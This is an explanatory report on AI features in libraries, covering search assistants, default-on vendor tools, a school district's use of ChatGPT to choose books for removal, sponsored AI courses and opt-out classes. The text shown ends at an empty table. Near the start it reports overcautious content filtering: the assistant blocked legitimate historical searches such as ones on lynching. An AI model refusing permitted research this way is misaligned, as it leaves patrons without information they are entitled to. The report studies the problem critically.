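The provider was Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for renting OpenAI's models. Clarivate's *Guardrails for Responsible AI* explains that cloud services like this automatically filter a model's input and output. The filters look for material such as violence, self-harm and hate, and they can mistake a historical question for a harmful one. The assistant sends the patron's question to the model before it searches, so a filter that rejects the word "lynching" prevents the search from running. Abstracts could also trigger the filter later, because an accurate abstract about a massacre describes violence. The books and articles were still available through the library's ordinary search, which did not go through the filter.

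Violence is not an obvious reason for "covid data" to have failed. Librarians asked Ex Libris which subjects the filter blocked and whether they could control it themselves, but they had not received a full answer by July 2025.

Clarivate later changed the filter settings. McKissock (2025), in *When AI Shadowbans Research*, described the problem as resolved on September 8, but Winona State University found on September 24 that many, though not necessarily all, of the failed searches now worked. The University of Aberdeen still tells users in *AI-Powered Searching with Primo Research Assistant* that filters may remove subjects a company considers sensitive.

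Singley was nearly certain that a student who got the error would change topic without telling anyone. Singley knows the students, but no one seems to have tested this prediction. If it is right, librarians will hear about only a small share of blocked searches. Clarivate says it introduced its first AI tools in May 2024, with filters that later proved too sensitive, so some users may have seen these errors for months before librarians discussed them with each other.

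The cause was less clear when the assistant gave incomplete and inaccurate answers about *No Other Land*, an Oscar-winning documentary by Palestinian and Israeli filmmakers. Singley suspected the filter but also considered that the index might have contained little about the film. Without an error message to show that something went wrong, a patron could easily take a thin answer as a sign that little research exists.

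### Deciding whether to leave a feature on

These cases come from universities and schools, but public libraries increasingly have similar features. On September 1, 2026, EBSCO turned on two AI features by default, one for searching and one for asking questions about a document. The change applied to the databases that Wisconsin provides statewide, according to BadgerLink's *Upcoming Change to EBSCO's AI-Assisted Search and AI Ask Features* (2026). Libraries could opt out, and the features stayed off for those that had already disabled them.

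EBSCO's reason for turning the features on by default was that many libraries had never done so themselves, because staff didn't know about the features, had other priorities or weren't sure who was responsible. But staff in that position are just as unlikely to turn the features off. EBSCO is therefore making the decision for the libraries least able to review it, and has replaced the opt-in approach that ALA favors with an opt-out one.

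Viewfinder, a free toolkit, can help libraries make a deliberate choice. Librarians and technology ethicists at four US universities developed it with some IMLS funding, and Montana State University Library's *Responsible AI in Libraries and Archives* offers it online and as a printable version. *Viewfinder Case Study* (McKelvey, 2026) describes using it at Montana State to think about AI search tools, summaries, recommendations and chatbots in licensed products. The exercise compared how different groups would weigh values such as privacy, transparency and cost, and produced a set of questions that libraries can ask about each feature.

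Participants start with a scenario and choose the three values that matter most to them. They then choose three from the position of someone else, such as a student or an administrator, and discuss where the two lists conflict. For an AI summary feature, a librarian might choose trust, privacy and education, then realize that a student with an essay due tomorrow would put speed first. The library could respond by leaving the rewritten search on and turning the summary off. The University of Lethbridge Library's *Are there generative AI tools in any of the resources* describes much the same arrangement wherever the vendor allows it.

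Staff at Colgate University used Viewfinder to consider a possible library chatbot. Nearly everyone named trust as a top value, and several groups wanted students to keep contact with real people. Staff found it hard to guess what others would value, and concluded that the exercise was better for starting a conversation than for making a decision (Finnell (2026), in *Organizational values inventory*). Department heads led groups that included none of their own staff, so that people could speak freely about subjects like job security. A library with four employees can't arrange that, but it could invite a few patrons and ask them directly what they value.

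Singley found the blocked searches by typing in a list of subjects, which any library can do. In about an hour, staff could run 20 searches on sensitive topics, including local ones, in both the AI feature and the ordinary search. They could repeat the searches after major updates. They should also ask what the feature adds to the free chatbots that patrons already use, as American Libraries' *5 Questions to Ask Your Vendors about AI* (2026) recommends.

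### Using ChatGPT to choose books for removal

In Mason City, Iowa, school officials used ChatGPT to decide which library books to remove. A state law signed in May 2023 required schools to exclude library books that depict sex acts. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why This School District Used A.I* describes how staff listed commonly challenged books that summer, then dropped those challenged for other reasons. The district entered about 50 titles into ChatGPT and removed 19, according to Pendharkar (2023), in *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban*. The removed books included Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*.

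The district asked ChatGPT whether each book contained "a description or depiction of a sex act," according to Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books*. It defended this mainly by saying that it had to comply before the school year began and that staff could not read everything in the libraries. The headline of Hagy (2023), *The Iowa school superintendent who used ChatGPT to ban books*, includes the explanation "We have more important things to do." At eight hours a book, one person would need ten working weeks to read 50 books. Using the chatbot may also have kept some books on the shelves, because a district in a hurry could have removed the whole list.

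PEN America, which campaigns for free expression, called the use of chatbots "a worrisome escalation" and said it would speed up censorship under a law that already restricted students' reading. The method also had problems because chatbots in 2023 answered such questions from what they had learned in training, without checking the book's text, and so could be wrong about any particular scene. Because the list came from complaints made elsewhere, a book with the same content that nobody had challenged would have stayed on the shelf.

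Much of the blame belongs to the law, which based removal on whether a book depicts a sex act, regardless of its quality or whether it suits a 17-year-old. A careful human reader applying the same test might also have removed *Beloved*. Using the chatbot, the district could apply the test without anyone there having to read the book and defend the decision.

Better models would fix only part of this problem. A current chatbot can process an entire novel if someone supplies the text, and should make fewer factual mistakes about its contents. But officials could then screen every book in a library instead of 50. Reading time has limited how many books anyone can remove, so PEN America's concern about speed becomes more serious as the tools improve.

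Public libraries usually consider challenges to books one at a time. In September 2025 a patron asked St. Louis Public Library to reconsider the age level of *10 Little Insects*, a graphic novel adapted from an adult murder mystery. Staff checked it against the collection policy, consulted professional reviews and moved it from the children's section to the teen section, where anyone can still borrow it. AI could help with such a review by finding the disputed pages, as long as a librarian then reads them in context.

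## Library schemes for access to AI tools and who pays

Some library patrons want to use chatbots, often because they think a job will require it. Several large library systems have set up schemes that offer AI tools or courses. Most of these schemes rely on technology companies for money, teaching material or both.

### What a library can offer

A library can provide access to AI in at least five ways, from a free chatbot in a browser to a model that no company controls.

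| Form of access | What it adds for someone with a phone and a free account | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot on a public computer | A keyboard, a large screen and someone to ask | People who can't get to a branch when it is open |
| Class with guided use | Practice and answers to questions | People who are at work or caring for someone at class time |
| Cardholder license for AI courses | Lessons and a certificate that normally cost money | People without an email address, or who struggle to study alone |
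| Shared subscription to paid models | Better models and higher usage limits | People who need the tool at home or when others are using it |
| Model run by a public body | An alternative to a company's terms | People who need features that only commercial products have |

For a patron with no phone or home internet, the public computer may be more useful than anything else in the table. Someone who already pays for a chatbot would gain little from a shared subscription but might gain a lot from a class. A patron who finishes a licensed course may still have only the free chatbot they started with, though course licenses are easy to mistake for access to AI itself.

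Toronto Public Library's *Create with Generative AI* directs patrons to the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The library acknowledges that these have "limited capabilities" and that people can use them anywhere. A patron who already has a phone therefore gains the use of a computer, staff help and advice on checking answers, but not access to any new chatbot.

Paid versions are harder to provide, and even a library with enough money might find nothing suitable to buy. The Urban Libraries Council's *AI Upskilling Initiative* (2025), an account of Toronto's program, mentions the high cost of AI tools and the lack of any licensing model for shared devices in public institutions. Companies usually sell subscriptions to individuals, or to employers that pay for each employee, but a library computer may have a different user every hour. A shared login would also weaken patrons' privacy.

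San José, California, may come closest to offering a shared subscription. San José State University's *Open Lab Hours at AI Center for Civic and Social Good* (2026) offers "powerful AI software" to anyone with a university card or a city library card. Whether this is better than a free account at home depends on which programs the lab's computers have.

### Toronto's program and its results

Toronto's scheme is the best documented. In December 2024 the library's board approved a sponsorship from Google worth US$2.0 million in cash and about US$240,000 in course fees over two years (Toronto Public Library, *Sponsorship for TPL AI Upskilling Initiative*, 2024). The library now gives the amount as $2.8 million, roughly US$2 million converted to Canadian dollars. That is about a fifth of the C$13 million Google divided among four Canadian organizations (Google, *Helping Build Canada’s AI Workforce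 with a $13 Million AI Opportunity Fund*).

Much of the teaching happens in learning circles, groups that meet weekly for four weeks to work through the Google AI Essentials course. A librarian leads each group, and in-person groups usually have about 15 members, according to Rickwood (2025) in *Check This Out*. Other people get scholarships to take the same course alone. Google's money also pays for conferences and for experts who spend several weeks at a branch giving workshops and individual advice.

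The circles are easier for some people to join than others. One online circle in April 2026 met on Thursdays from 2 to 4 p.m., and Toronto Public Library required a library card, an email address and a commitment to all four sessions. Ab Velasco, who runs the program, told Rickwood that participants included young professionals, teachers, professors and retirees. The sponsorship was meant mainly for "equity-deserving groups," such as newcomers and people on low incomes, but the library's published totals don't show how many participants belonged to these groups.

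From April to September 2025, 607 people took part in 37 circles. They made 1,956 visits, an average of just over three each. The library planned to reach 2,160 learners over the 21-month program and reached 28% of that number in the first six months, which is almost exactly on schedule.

The program as a whole was behind schedule. Toronto Public Library's *AI Upskilling Initiative wins Minister’s Award for Innovation* reports that the library aimed to train 11,000 people by December 2026 but reached 2,400 in 2025, which left 8,600 for 2026. Google's cash will come to about C$255 a person if the library meets the target, or about C$580 if it trains only as many people in 2026 as in 2025.

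Enrollment figures measure how many people a program reaches, not how much they benefit. Someone who attends four sessions and never uses a chatbot again counts the same as someone who finds a job. Toronto's library also surveyed learners, and 95% of those who answered felt more confident using AI tools. But people can gain confidence without getting better at spotting a chatbot's mistakes, and learners who dropped out may not have answered. The library planned to complete a formal evaluation in 2026.

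### San José's AI center

On March 3, 2026, San José opened its AI Center for Civic and Social Good in a downtown library that the city shares with San José State University. San José Public Library's *City of San José and San José State University Open AI Center* (2026) advertises free classes for beginners and advanced users, and drop-in hours for cardholders. The center cost about $800,000, partly funded by an Adobe grant, according to *San Jose Opens New AI Training Center at Downtown MLK Jr. Library*, a post on the local San Jose Blog (2026). Dorsey's *City of San Jose, SJSU launch public AI center* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Adobe agreed to provide free workforce training there.

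The first workshops, on April 8, covered everyday uses of AI for older people and job applications for job seekers. They were part of a citywide program called AI for All. Smart Cities Dive reported that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Bay Area Council, a business association, backed the program. Residents can take the companies' courses online for free.

The Bay Area Council's *AI for All* lists 500 "library check-out style licenses" for Google's courses. San José's library has more than 760,000 members, or about 1,500 per license. If licenses can be reused and each borrower keeps one for a month, 6,000 people a year could take a course. The organizers plan to measure success by the number of residents trained and certified, participation by priority groups, and satisfaction. These measures would not show whether job seekers who took a course found work sooner than those who didn't.

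Like San José, Osceola County, Florida, is putting AI into a library building. In late 2025 it began building a "library without books", with labs for AI, coding and virtual reality, according to Route Fifty's *How libraries can help the public engage with AI* (2026).

### Statewide courses and training for staff

Georgia's scheme requires much less from each library. Since July 2026, anyone with a Georgia public library card has been able to register for Google's AI courses and career certificates for free. A cardholder in a small town gets the same courses as one in Atlanta, and the local library doesn't need a teacher. But the courses are online and self-paced, so they are least useful to people who need help in person.

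Google's *We’re partnering with the Georgia Public Library Service* (2026) states that over 70% of career certificate graduates report a positive career outcome within six months. The figure covers courses in fields such as data analytics, not the AI course, and excludes people who enrolled but didn't finish. It also doesn't show how many graduates would have had the same success without the certificate.

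Other schemes train library staff first. New Jersey's network started on July 1, 2026, with five library systems, those of Jersey City and of Mercer, Somerset, Camden and Burlington counties. Their staff take courses on AI, run free workshops for the public, and then train staff at other libraries. LibraryLinkNJ's *NJ AI Library Learning Network* (2026) names the state's AI Hub as a partner. Microsoft and the computing company CoreWeave founded the Hub with Princeton University and the state's economic development authority.

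New York City's three library systems have a similar plan. Training was to begin in summer 2026 for staff and in the fall for patrons, according to Day of AI (2026), which provides it. The city's economic development corporation leads the project and calls "advancing AI adoption" a core strategy. Librarians who follow ALA's guidance would want patrons to be free to decide against adopting AI.

PLA and Microsoft also announced free AI training for public library workers in 2026. They had worked together before, when Microsoft's charitable arm donated $400,000 for technology and digital skills in rural libraries (Public Library Association, 2019). States can run such training without a large AI company. The Library of Michigan's *Public Library Artificial Intelligence (AI) Capacity Building Cohort* offers up to 24 library workers five live sessions, each with at least an hour of hands-on work.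 The Galecia Group, a library technology firm, teaches the sessions on its own training platform.

| Scheme | Start | Partners from outside the library | Published money | Published reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | April 2025 | Google | US$2.0 million, plus course fees | 2,400 people in 2025 |
| San José | March 2026 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Adobe | About $800,000 for the center | 500 course licenses |
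| New York City | Summer 2026 | Economic development corporation, Day of AI | None | 125 staff at a planning workshop |
| New Jersey | July 2026 | AI Hub, cofounded by Microsoft and CoreWeave | None | Five library systems |
| Georgia | July 2026 | Google | None | None |
| PLA | 2026 | Microsoft | None | None |

Only Toronto has published how many members of the public took part. The schemes that started in summer 2026 are too new to have much data, but the partners could still have published what each of them was contributing.

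### A model outside company control

Supporters of "public AI" want governments and nonprofits to build and run AI systems as they do roads or libraries. The Public AI Network's *2024 Public AI White Paper* (2024) argues that societies can create AI technologies instead of only consuming them, and calls for public investment in AI infrastructure.

A related nonprofit group, the Public AI Libraries Project, wants to offer AI tools through libraries. Its team has four technologists and three librarians. The group compares its service to a database subscription, in which the library pays for shared access to a bundle of tools for chatting, coding and making images, music or video. Patrons use the tools at a workstation. Someone who now uses a free account could get more tools this way, without giving a company an email address.

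It isn't clear whether any library has adopted the service. The project's website invites libraries to join a pilot and has a photo captioned "Library AI workstation in use," but its description of the service doesn't list any participating libraries, the price or the models. If the service includes commercial models, the library would be buying a shared subscription through a nonprofit, and the companies that make them would still decide how the chatbots answer.

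Swiss public universities released a publicly built model, Apertus, in 2025. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), published by a German foundation, makes the case for more such models. Neither is a library scheme, and library schemes with published terms are hard to find outside North America. A national or state library would be a sensible place to try running a public model, because a local library with four staff could not maintain one, and patrons would have little reason to use a model much worse than free ChatGPT.

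### The fight over federal library money

Libraries might depend less on companies if they could count on public money for new projects. The main federal source of that money in the United States, the Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS), nearly disappeared in 2025. An executive order in March threatened to dismantle it, and the White House then proposed just enough funding to close it. The attorneys general of 21 states sued, and a federal court in Rhode Island struck down the dismantling on November 21. The administration withdrew its appeal in April 2026 (American Library Association, *Trump administration withdraws appeal, securing historic victory for libraries and IMLS*, 2026). The American Library Association (ALA) settled its own lawsuit the same week (Hollywood Entertainment News, *ALA Settles Lawsuit in Case Against Trump’s Dismantling of IMLS*).

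Congress had already rejected closing the Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS). The budget that President Trump signed on February 3, 2026, gave IMLS $291.8 million, about 1% less than the year before. Grants to state libraries, the largest federal program for libraries, rose slightly to $181.4 million. But the Congressional Research Service's *National Foundation on the Arts and Humanities* (2026) also shows that funding for an information literacy task force, one of the budget items closest to AI teaching, fell from $4.0 million to $2.0 million.

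IMLS's funding remains uncertain. Trump proposed $6 million for 2027 to shut the agency down, while a House subcommittee backed another $291.8 million in June, according to the American Library Association (2026).

Most public libraries would have stayed open without the Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS), because they get little of their revenue from the federal government. But they would have lost a source of money for statewide services, staff training and experiments, which AI companies also offer to fund. A state library that fears losing its federal grant has more reason to accept free courses from Google and less power to negotiate their terms.

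There is little evidence, however, that the 2025 crisis caused the current partnerships. Toronto is in Canada and approved Google's money before the executive order. Microsoft's gift to PLA came six years earlier, so company money was attractive even when federal funding was safer.

Public money can also be tied to a political agenda. In February 2026, the Institute of Museum and Library Services (2026) announced $4.18 million for eight AI projects in museums and libraries under a headline about supporting "the Trump AI Action Plan." Google's cash gift to Toronto alone was about half that amount. American Libraries' *Federal Funding for Libraries Prevails* (2026) advised libraries to review the terms of federal grants with a lawyer before applying.

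### Whether sponsorship turns libraries into marketing channels

Critics argue that companies pay for AI teaching because they benefit from it. The Modern Language Association's *AI Literacy Initiatives and the Circulation of Power* (2026) applies Deborah Brandt's idea of a "literacy sponsor," anyone who supports or controls people's learning and benefits from it. It names Google, Oracle, Intel and Apple, which signed a White House pledge on AI education. Library Freedom Project's *Critical AI in Higher Education Toolkit 2026* (2026) calls AI a "marketing term" as well as a set of technologies. The group would presumably see a company's AI course as more marketing.

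Brandt's definition of a sponsor is broad enough to include public libraries, which gain visitors and political support from their classes. Calling a company a sponsor therefore doesn't show that its sponsorship is harmful. The harm depends on what the company gets and whether it influences what people learn.

In Toronto, Google got favorable publicity, much of it from the library. The library's foundation told the board that the proposal did not require recognition, but recommended thanking Google on web pages, in program materials and in a news release. Google's logo now appears on the library's page about AI tools. Toronto Public Library's *TPL AI Upskilling Initiative* (2025) quotes a learner's praise for "this incredible course by Google," but has an X in place of both the number of participants and the satisfaction rate. A library can thank a donor, but it shouldn't publish testimonials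 for the donor's product before it has results.

The library also lists Google's competitors, and the agreement specified AI tools from more than one company, which is good evidence that Google didn't buy exclusive promotion. San José goes further by putting courses from three rivals on one page. Although they compete as sponsors, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all benefit if more people use chatbots.

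### What the company courses teach

The companies' course descriptions in San José differ more than one might expect:

| Course | Main content | Treatment of risks | Account needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Essentials | Generating ideas, speeding up daily work, writing prompts | Biases and avoiding harm | Coursera |
| Anthropic's AI Fluency | Delegation, description, discernment and diligence | Limits of AI; ethical and safe use | Skilljar |
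| OpenAI's ChatGPT Fundamentals | How ChatGPT works and why it is useful at work | Data security | None for the videos |

Anthropic's course is the least tied to a product. Two professors developed its framework, and a Creative Commons license lets others reuse it under certain conditions. A librarian could probably adapt it for a class that uses a different chatbot. OpenAI's course focuses on one product, as its name shows.

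OpenAI's description could also mislead library patrons. It lists data security among ChatGPT's benefits because "enterprise chats" are encrypted and not used for training by default. This is accurate for business customers, but the promise about training doesn't cover a job seeker with a free account, and a librarian teaching the course should make that clear.

None of the descriptions mentions how to turn AI features off, although Anthropic's unit on delegation may cover when not to use AI. Library Freedom Project's *Critical AI Resource List* (2026) includes guides to removing AI from web searches and avoiding it in everyday devices. A patron annoyed by AI summaries might value these skills more than advice on prompts, and a library that uses a company's course can easily add them.

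Two AI training projects in New Jersey have different funders and different emphases. The network linked to the AI Hub teaches basic AI skills, with an emphasis on job seekers and small businesses. The state library also has a federal grant to develop AI training with libraries in Montana and Hawai‘i and with InnovateUS, part of a research group called The Governance Lab. Institute of Museum and Library Services' *New Jersey State Library* describes this second project as aiming to strengthen civic engagement and connect residents with local government. Two projects are too few to prove that funders determine content, and the Hub's founders also include a state economic development authority, which has its own reasons to emphasize work.

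### How much control libraries keep

The strongest defense of sponsorship is that librarians run the classes, not the company. Velasco says Toronto's staff are open about risks to privacy, safety and the environment, and teach learners to check what AI produces. In 2026 the library sought an expert on AI literacy, public policy and governance for a 12-week residency, according to Govly's *Toronto Public Library seeks Innovator in Residence for AI Literacy* (2026). Google's sponsorship includes four such residencies, so the company is probably helping to pay for public classes on how to govern AI companies.

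A skeptical learner has a much better chance of being heard in a four-week library circle than at some company-run events. *When Google brought its monorail to my campus* describes a Google event at a university that left about 12 minutes for questions. kconrad, who teaches critical AI literacy, sat through almost two hours of it and never got to ask one.

But librarians can only add criticism when they are present. More than 400 people in Toronto received scholarships for Google's course in 2025, and they could take it without joining a learning circle. Georgia's cardholders also study on their own. This defense is therefore stronger for learning circles than for course licenses.

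The public terms of Google's sponsorship in Toronto give some support to both sides. Google required two reports on the program's results. The board papers mention neither a right for Google to approve other classes nor a clause protecting the library's independence. The board approved the sponsorship eight weeks before it considered the library's AI policy. The sponsor's name was confidential at the time of the vote, so residents who objected to Google couldn't have told the board in advance.

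Defenders also say that libraries need the money. Toronto Public Library staff told the board that fundraising was critical to the library's goals, "especially in areas of innovation." However, Toronto's *Sponsorship Policy* (2025) treats public funding as the library's main source of funding. The AI program was one of only two sponsorships above $500,000 in 2025, according to the library's *2025 Fundraising Update* (2026), so the branches do not depend on Google's money to stay open. That money pays for a new service that the library might otherwise have run on a smaller scale or not at all.

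Accepting company money for AI classes seems reasonable if the library publishes the terms before its board votes, chooses its own teachers and can use competing products or none. The company should also have no say over classes that criticize it. A small library has less power than Toronto's to insist on these conditions, which is a good reason for state libraries to negotiate for it and publish the agreement.

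Libraries also need a plan for when sponsorship ends. Toronto Public Library has relied on Google before, for Wi-Fi hotspots and an IT certificate program. Its *Google IT Support Professional Certificate Program* (2019) describes the certificate program as originally understood to be a naming-rights deal. The AI sponsorship ends in December 2026, after which the library will have to pay for the circles itself, cut them back or find another sponsor. It will have less bargaining power if patrons have come to expect the circles.

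## AI classes in libraries and what people learn

Librarians plan AI classes with three aims. The first is to teach people to use AI tools, such as by writing a prompt that produces a usable cover letter. The second is to teach them to recognize when a chatbot's answer needs checking and what could go wrong if it is false. The third is to teach them how to decline AI or switch it off.

People can achieve one of these aims without the others. For example, a person may write good prompts but believe every answer, or turn off AI summaries on a phone but still be fooled by a scam call that uses a cloned voice.

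Many libraries combine the aims in one session. Tamworth Library's *A.I. Tools Workshop*, in April 2026, covered what the AI features in email, browsers and social media do and how to adjust them or turn them off. ALA's *Patron Training* page, updated in October 2026, suggests that any library can start with what AI is, how to evaluate its output and what data it collects, and can offer classes on AI at work or creative uses later. That order teaches judgment before skill, but many libraries start with the tools.

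### Frisco's pop-ups, workshops and kits

*Empowering Communities* (Gascó-Hernández, Sari and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI program at the public library in Frisco, Texas, based on interviews with nine staff members and two outside partners. Frisco is an easier place than most to run AI classes. It has about 247,000 residents, with a median household income above $140,000, and more than 65% of those aged 25 and over have a bachelor's degree. The library gets over a million visits a year.

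The library ran its first AI activity in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. Staff built classes around a Google kit for making a voice-activated speaker, then packaged the kits for people to take home. Adults who know some Python programming can customize the speaker. This teaches something about how voice assistants work, but it does little to help patrons decide whether to trust a chatbot.

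For the pop-ups, staff take a cart with monitors and laptops to a busy place such as the lobby and give demonstrations for about 45 minutes. They don't advertise or ask people to register, so they can reach patrons who came in for something else. One pop-up was about telling AI-made images from human-made ones. Others covered music, family history, health and tools for teachers.

The workshops take place in the computer lab, where a staff member gives a short presentation and then helps people try sample prompts. Sessions include an introduction to ChatGPT, one on career planning with AI, and one on scams. Most are for beginners, and attendance averages 20 per class. Participants in the library's AI programs range from elementary school students to people over 50.

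Most of the staff involved have no background in computing and learn about AI through online courses. They told the researchers that one activity may take about ten hours to plan, and that its content can be out of date within a month. For a class of 20, that is half an hour of preparation per learner. Repeating the class would reduce the preparation per learner, but only until the tool changes. At a library with four full-time staff, ten hours is about 6% of the staff's combined working hours for a week.

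Staff usually teach free or cheap tools so that people can keep using them after the class. Instructors then can't demonstrate features that only subscribers get, but these tools still seem the right choice for beginners, who would gain little from practicing on a product they can't afford.

Some employees doubted that they knew enough about AI to lead a discussion. The library also struggled to reach low-income residents, who may not know that classes are free. Gascó-Hernández and colleagues conclude that pop-ups may not always be effective, and that many communities may prefer structured sessions with clear objectives and hands-on practice.

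Staff believed that the program increased patrons' knowledge and reduced their fear of AI. Neither belief has much support, because the researchers interviewed no patrons and reported no test results. Less fear is also an improvement only in some cases, such as when a patron had been too nervous to try a chatbot, but not when a patron stops worrying about entering medical details into one.

### Queens and "We Are AI"

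Huang, Gascó-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Communities*, interviewed 15 employees of the library system in Queens, a borough of New York City, in October and November 2024. Queens has 2.4 million residents. More than half speak a language other than English at home, and about 13% live below the poverty line.

The best-known AI course in Queens, "We Are AI," grew out of a public hearing at Queens Public Library. The hearing was for a task force that New York's mayor set up in 2018 on the automated systems city agencies use to help make decisions about residents. Library staff noticed how much people wanted to know about AI, and the library then developed the course with Peer 2 Peer University and New York University's Center for Responsible AI.

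After a trial run with staff, the library launched the course on March 24, 2022, and ran it twice for the public. Participants met in person over five weeks, with one module for each:

1. "What is AI" explained algorithms and how they relate to AI.
2. "Learning from Data" covered how software learns from examples to sort things into categories.
3. "Who Lives, Who Dies, Who Decides" used self-driving car accidents and the trolley problem, a puzzle about sacrificing one person to save others, to discuss ethics.
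4. "All About That Bias" showed how poor data can lead to unfair predictions.
5. "We Are AI" examined a tool for assessing risks to children in New York's child welfare system.

This syllabus is almost entirely about judgment. It also covers AI that patrons cannot decline, such as a child welfare agency's software. The course predates ChatGPT by eight months, so a library using it now would need to add material on chatbots. The modules on data and bias would need less revision than a lesson on a particular product.

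Staff said that feedback was generally positive but that the course seemed somewhat hard for people who knew little about AI. Five weeks is also a big commitment for anyone with changing shifts or young children.

The library's newer workshops emphasize skill. Its Job and Business Academy teaches people to use ChatGPT and Gemini for job searches, résumés and cover letters. Huang, Gascó-Hernandez and Gil-Garcia report in *Enabling Inclusive Civic Engagement in AI Initiatives* that some sessions are in Mandarin or Spanish. Teachers in these sessions should demonstrate the chatbot in the learners' language instead of only translating the slides. In the June 2026 voting test, chatbots gave fewer accurate and complete answers in Spanish than in English, so learners who see only English examples might expect too much of its answers in their own language.

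Some of Queens Public Library's 62 branches lack the staff or money to run AI programs. New classes compete for attention with hundreds of other programs every week. When an employee leaves, the library can lose their knowledge of a course. It also sometimes has to pay outside instructors.

Neither study of Queens includes attendance figures. Huang, Gascó-Hernandez and Gil-Garcia acknowledge that their conclusions come only from library staff. The Urban Libraries Council, a membership group that includes Queens, was also a partner in the research on Queens and Frisco. Its involvement is another reason not to treat the findings as an independent evaluation of what patrons learned, though it doesn't make them wrong.

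### "Bye Bye AI" and classes on opting out

The library class that drew the most public attention in 2026 was about avoiding AI. North Chatham Free Library, in upstate New York, has about 800 cardholders and one full-time librarian, its director. Its poster for the "Bye Bye AI" event received more than 8,000 likes on Facebook before the event took place, and people from elsewhere asked whether they could take part remotely.

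The idea for a small-town US library's class on turning off AI features came from patrons, according to 凤凰网's *美国小镇图书馆将开“告别AI”课，帮居民关闭手机电脑AI功能* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Business Insider story. Gmail's automatic replies and suggested text irritated some patrons, and others worried about new AI features in services they relied on. The library already offered weekly technology help and had run an introduction to AI for older adults in April. The director was willing to help people write better prompts, but more often met patrons who had never used AI and didn't want to.

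"Bye Bye AI" was planned as a drop-in session to help people turn off unwanted AI features on their own phones and computers. The director could help only a few people at a time and said before the event that 20 visitors would be a lot. In *My Tiny Hometown Library Put on a 'Bye Bye AI' Event*, Stillman (2026) saw the online response to the poster as a sign of a growing backlash against AI. That may be right, but liking a poster doesn't show that someone would attend a class, let alone give up AI.

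The director got the idea from an online talk by Hannah Cyrus of Bangor Public Library in Maine. Hundreds of librarians have asked Cyrus for her class materials. In *Refusal as Instruction*, Cyrus (2026) argues that libraries should help patrons reject technology as much as adopt it. She disputes the idea that technology is neutral, and says patrons may want help resisting data brokers (companies that trade in personal information), among other things. McElroy's idea of "media quiteracy" is similar. The term comes from Good and Ciccone, who think media literacy should include chances to resist and reshape particular technologies.

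A librarian named Bailey teaches a more structured, hour-long version in South Philadelphia. He first explains how chatbots work and why people might use or avoid them, then projects step-by-step instructions for turning off AI features on popular platforms and devices, according to a TechCrunch extract in infoDOCKET's *Librarians are hosting viral avoiding AI workshops* (2026). This format can serve a full room, but drop-in help is better for someone whose phone doesn't match the instructions.

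The steps for turning off AI features often differ between devices, and a printed handout would soon need correcting. *How to disable or avoid intrusive AI*, a guide by a librarian who often gets this question at drop-in sessions, lists different menus for the Windows and Mac versions of Adobe Acrobat. Some Android users can uninstall Google's Gemini app, but others can't, depending on who made the phone. If the power button opens Gemini, the owner has to find a setting under "Gestures," and the guide gives a fallback in case that doesn't work.

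Other libraries have adopted the format. The library in Paso Robles, California, scheduled a class called "Avoiding AI: Learn How to Opt-Out" for October 27 (Paso Robles Daily News, *Library class to show how to opt out of artificial intelligence features*, 2026). The library in Eugene, Oregon, designed its own workshop to give people control over how they use AI (Heffron, *Eugene library holds workshop to educate public on how to opt out*, November 2026).

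Some libraries work with advocacy groups. Brooklyn Public Library's *CyPurr Session* (2026) paired an introduction to AI and surveillance with an hour in which participants changed settings together, led by a cybersecurity collective that wants a "more private and just future of tech." Seattle Public Library's *Understanding AI for Older Adults* (2025) announced workshops with the AI Safety Awareness Project, a volunteer group that teaches the benefits and risks of AI and how the public can contribute to AI safety. Library Freedom Project's handout *Avoiding AI* (2026) goes furthest, treating opting out personally as insufficient and directing readers to a guide to fighting data centers.

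Libraries should hold these groups to the same standard as a company that supplies a course, and keep control of the content. A library can reasonably offer a campaign guide as a handout, but patrons who come for help turning off Gmail's suggestions haven't asked to join a campaign.

Opt-out classes may steer people away from tools that could help them, especially people who have never tried one. Bailey's opening explanation partly addresses this concern by covering reasons for and against using AI, and people can easily change their settings back. A more important limitation is that switching off a feature protects people only from that feature. They still need judgment to deal with AI-made images, AI-written books and employers' hiring software.

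### What the libraries measured

There are at least five ways to measure what a class achieves. Attendance shows how many people came, satisfaction ratings show whether they liked it, and self-rated confidence shows how able they feel. Only a test can show whether they know more, and only a later check can show whether they act differently.

| Case | Attendance | Satisfaction | Self-rated confidence | Tested knowledge | Later behavior |
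|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frisco | About 20 per class | No figures | Staff impressions only | None reported | None reported |
| Queens | No figures | Staff impressions only | No figures | None reported | None reported |
| North Chatham | No figures | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Toronto | 2,400 people in 2025 | No overall rate | 95% of those who answered felt more confident | None reported | None reported |

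None of the four has reported testing what people learned. Toronto has the best figures, but its main result is about confidence, not knowledge. A good lesson on invented citations might lower people's confidence, and a library that judged classes by confidence would then count it as a failure.

The results of opt-out classes are the easiest to check, because a feature is either on or off when the patron leaves. A librarian could record this without knowing anything else about them. A second check after a month would be more useful, since an update may have turned the feature back on, or the patron may have found that they missed it.

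### What controlled studies suggest

No one seems to have published a controlled study of a public library's AI class, so the closest evidence comes from other settings. A controlled study would compare people who took the class with similar people who didn't. Without that comparison, a library can't tell whether people improved because of the class or because they spent another month using chatbots.

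In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned high school students to read either a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and its proper use, or an unrelated text. The students then solved math puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, half of which was wrong. Overall, they followed the wrong advice 52.1% of the time, and reading about ChatGPT did not significantly reduce this. But students who had read about ChatGPT ignored more of its correct advice. The text seems to have made them more distrustful but no better at telling good advice from bad.

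The result comes from teenagers who read a short text, so it may not carry over to adults in a library class with a teacher. It does show that a library would need to measure how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. The table gives an invented example in which a patron sees 20 chatbot answers, ten right and ten wrong, and decides which to accept.

| Patron | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions out of 20 |
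|---|---|---|---|
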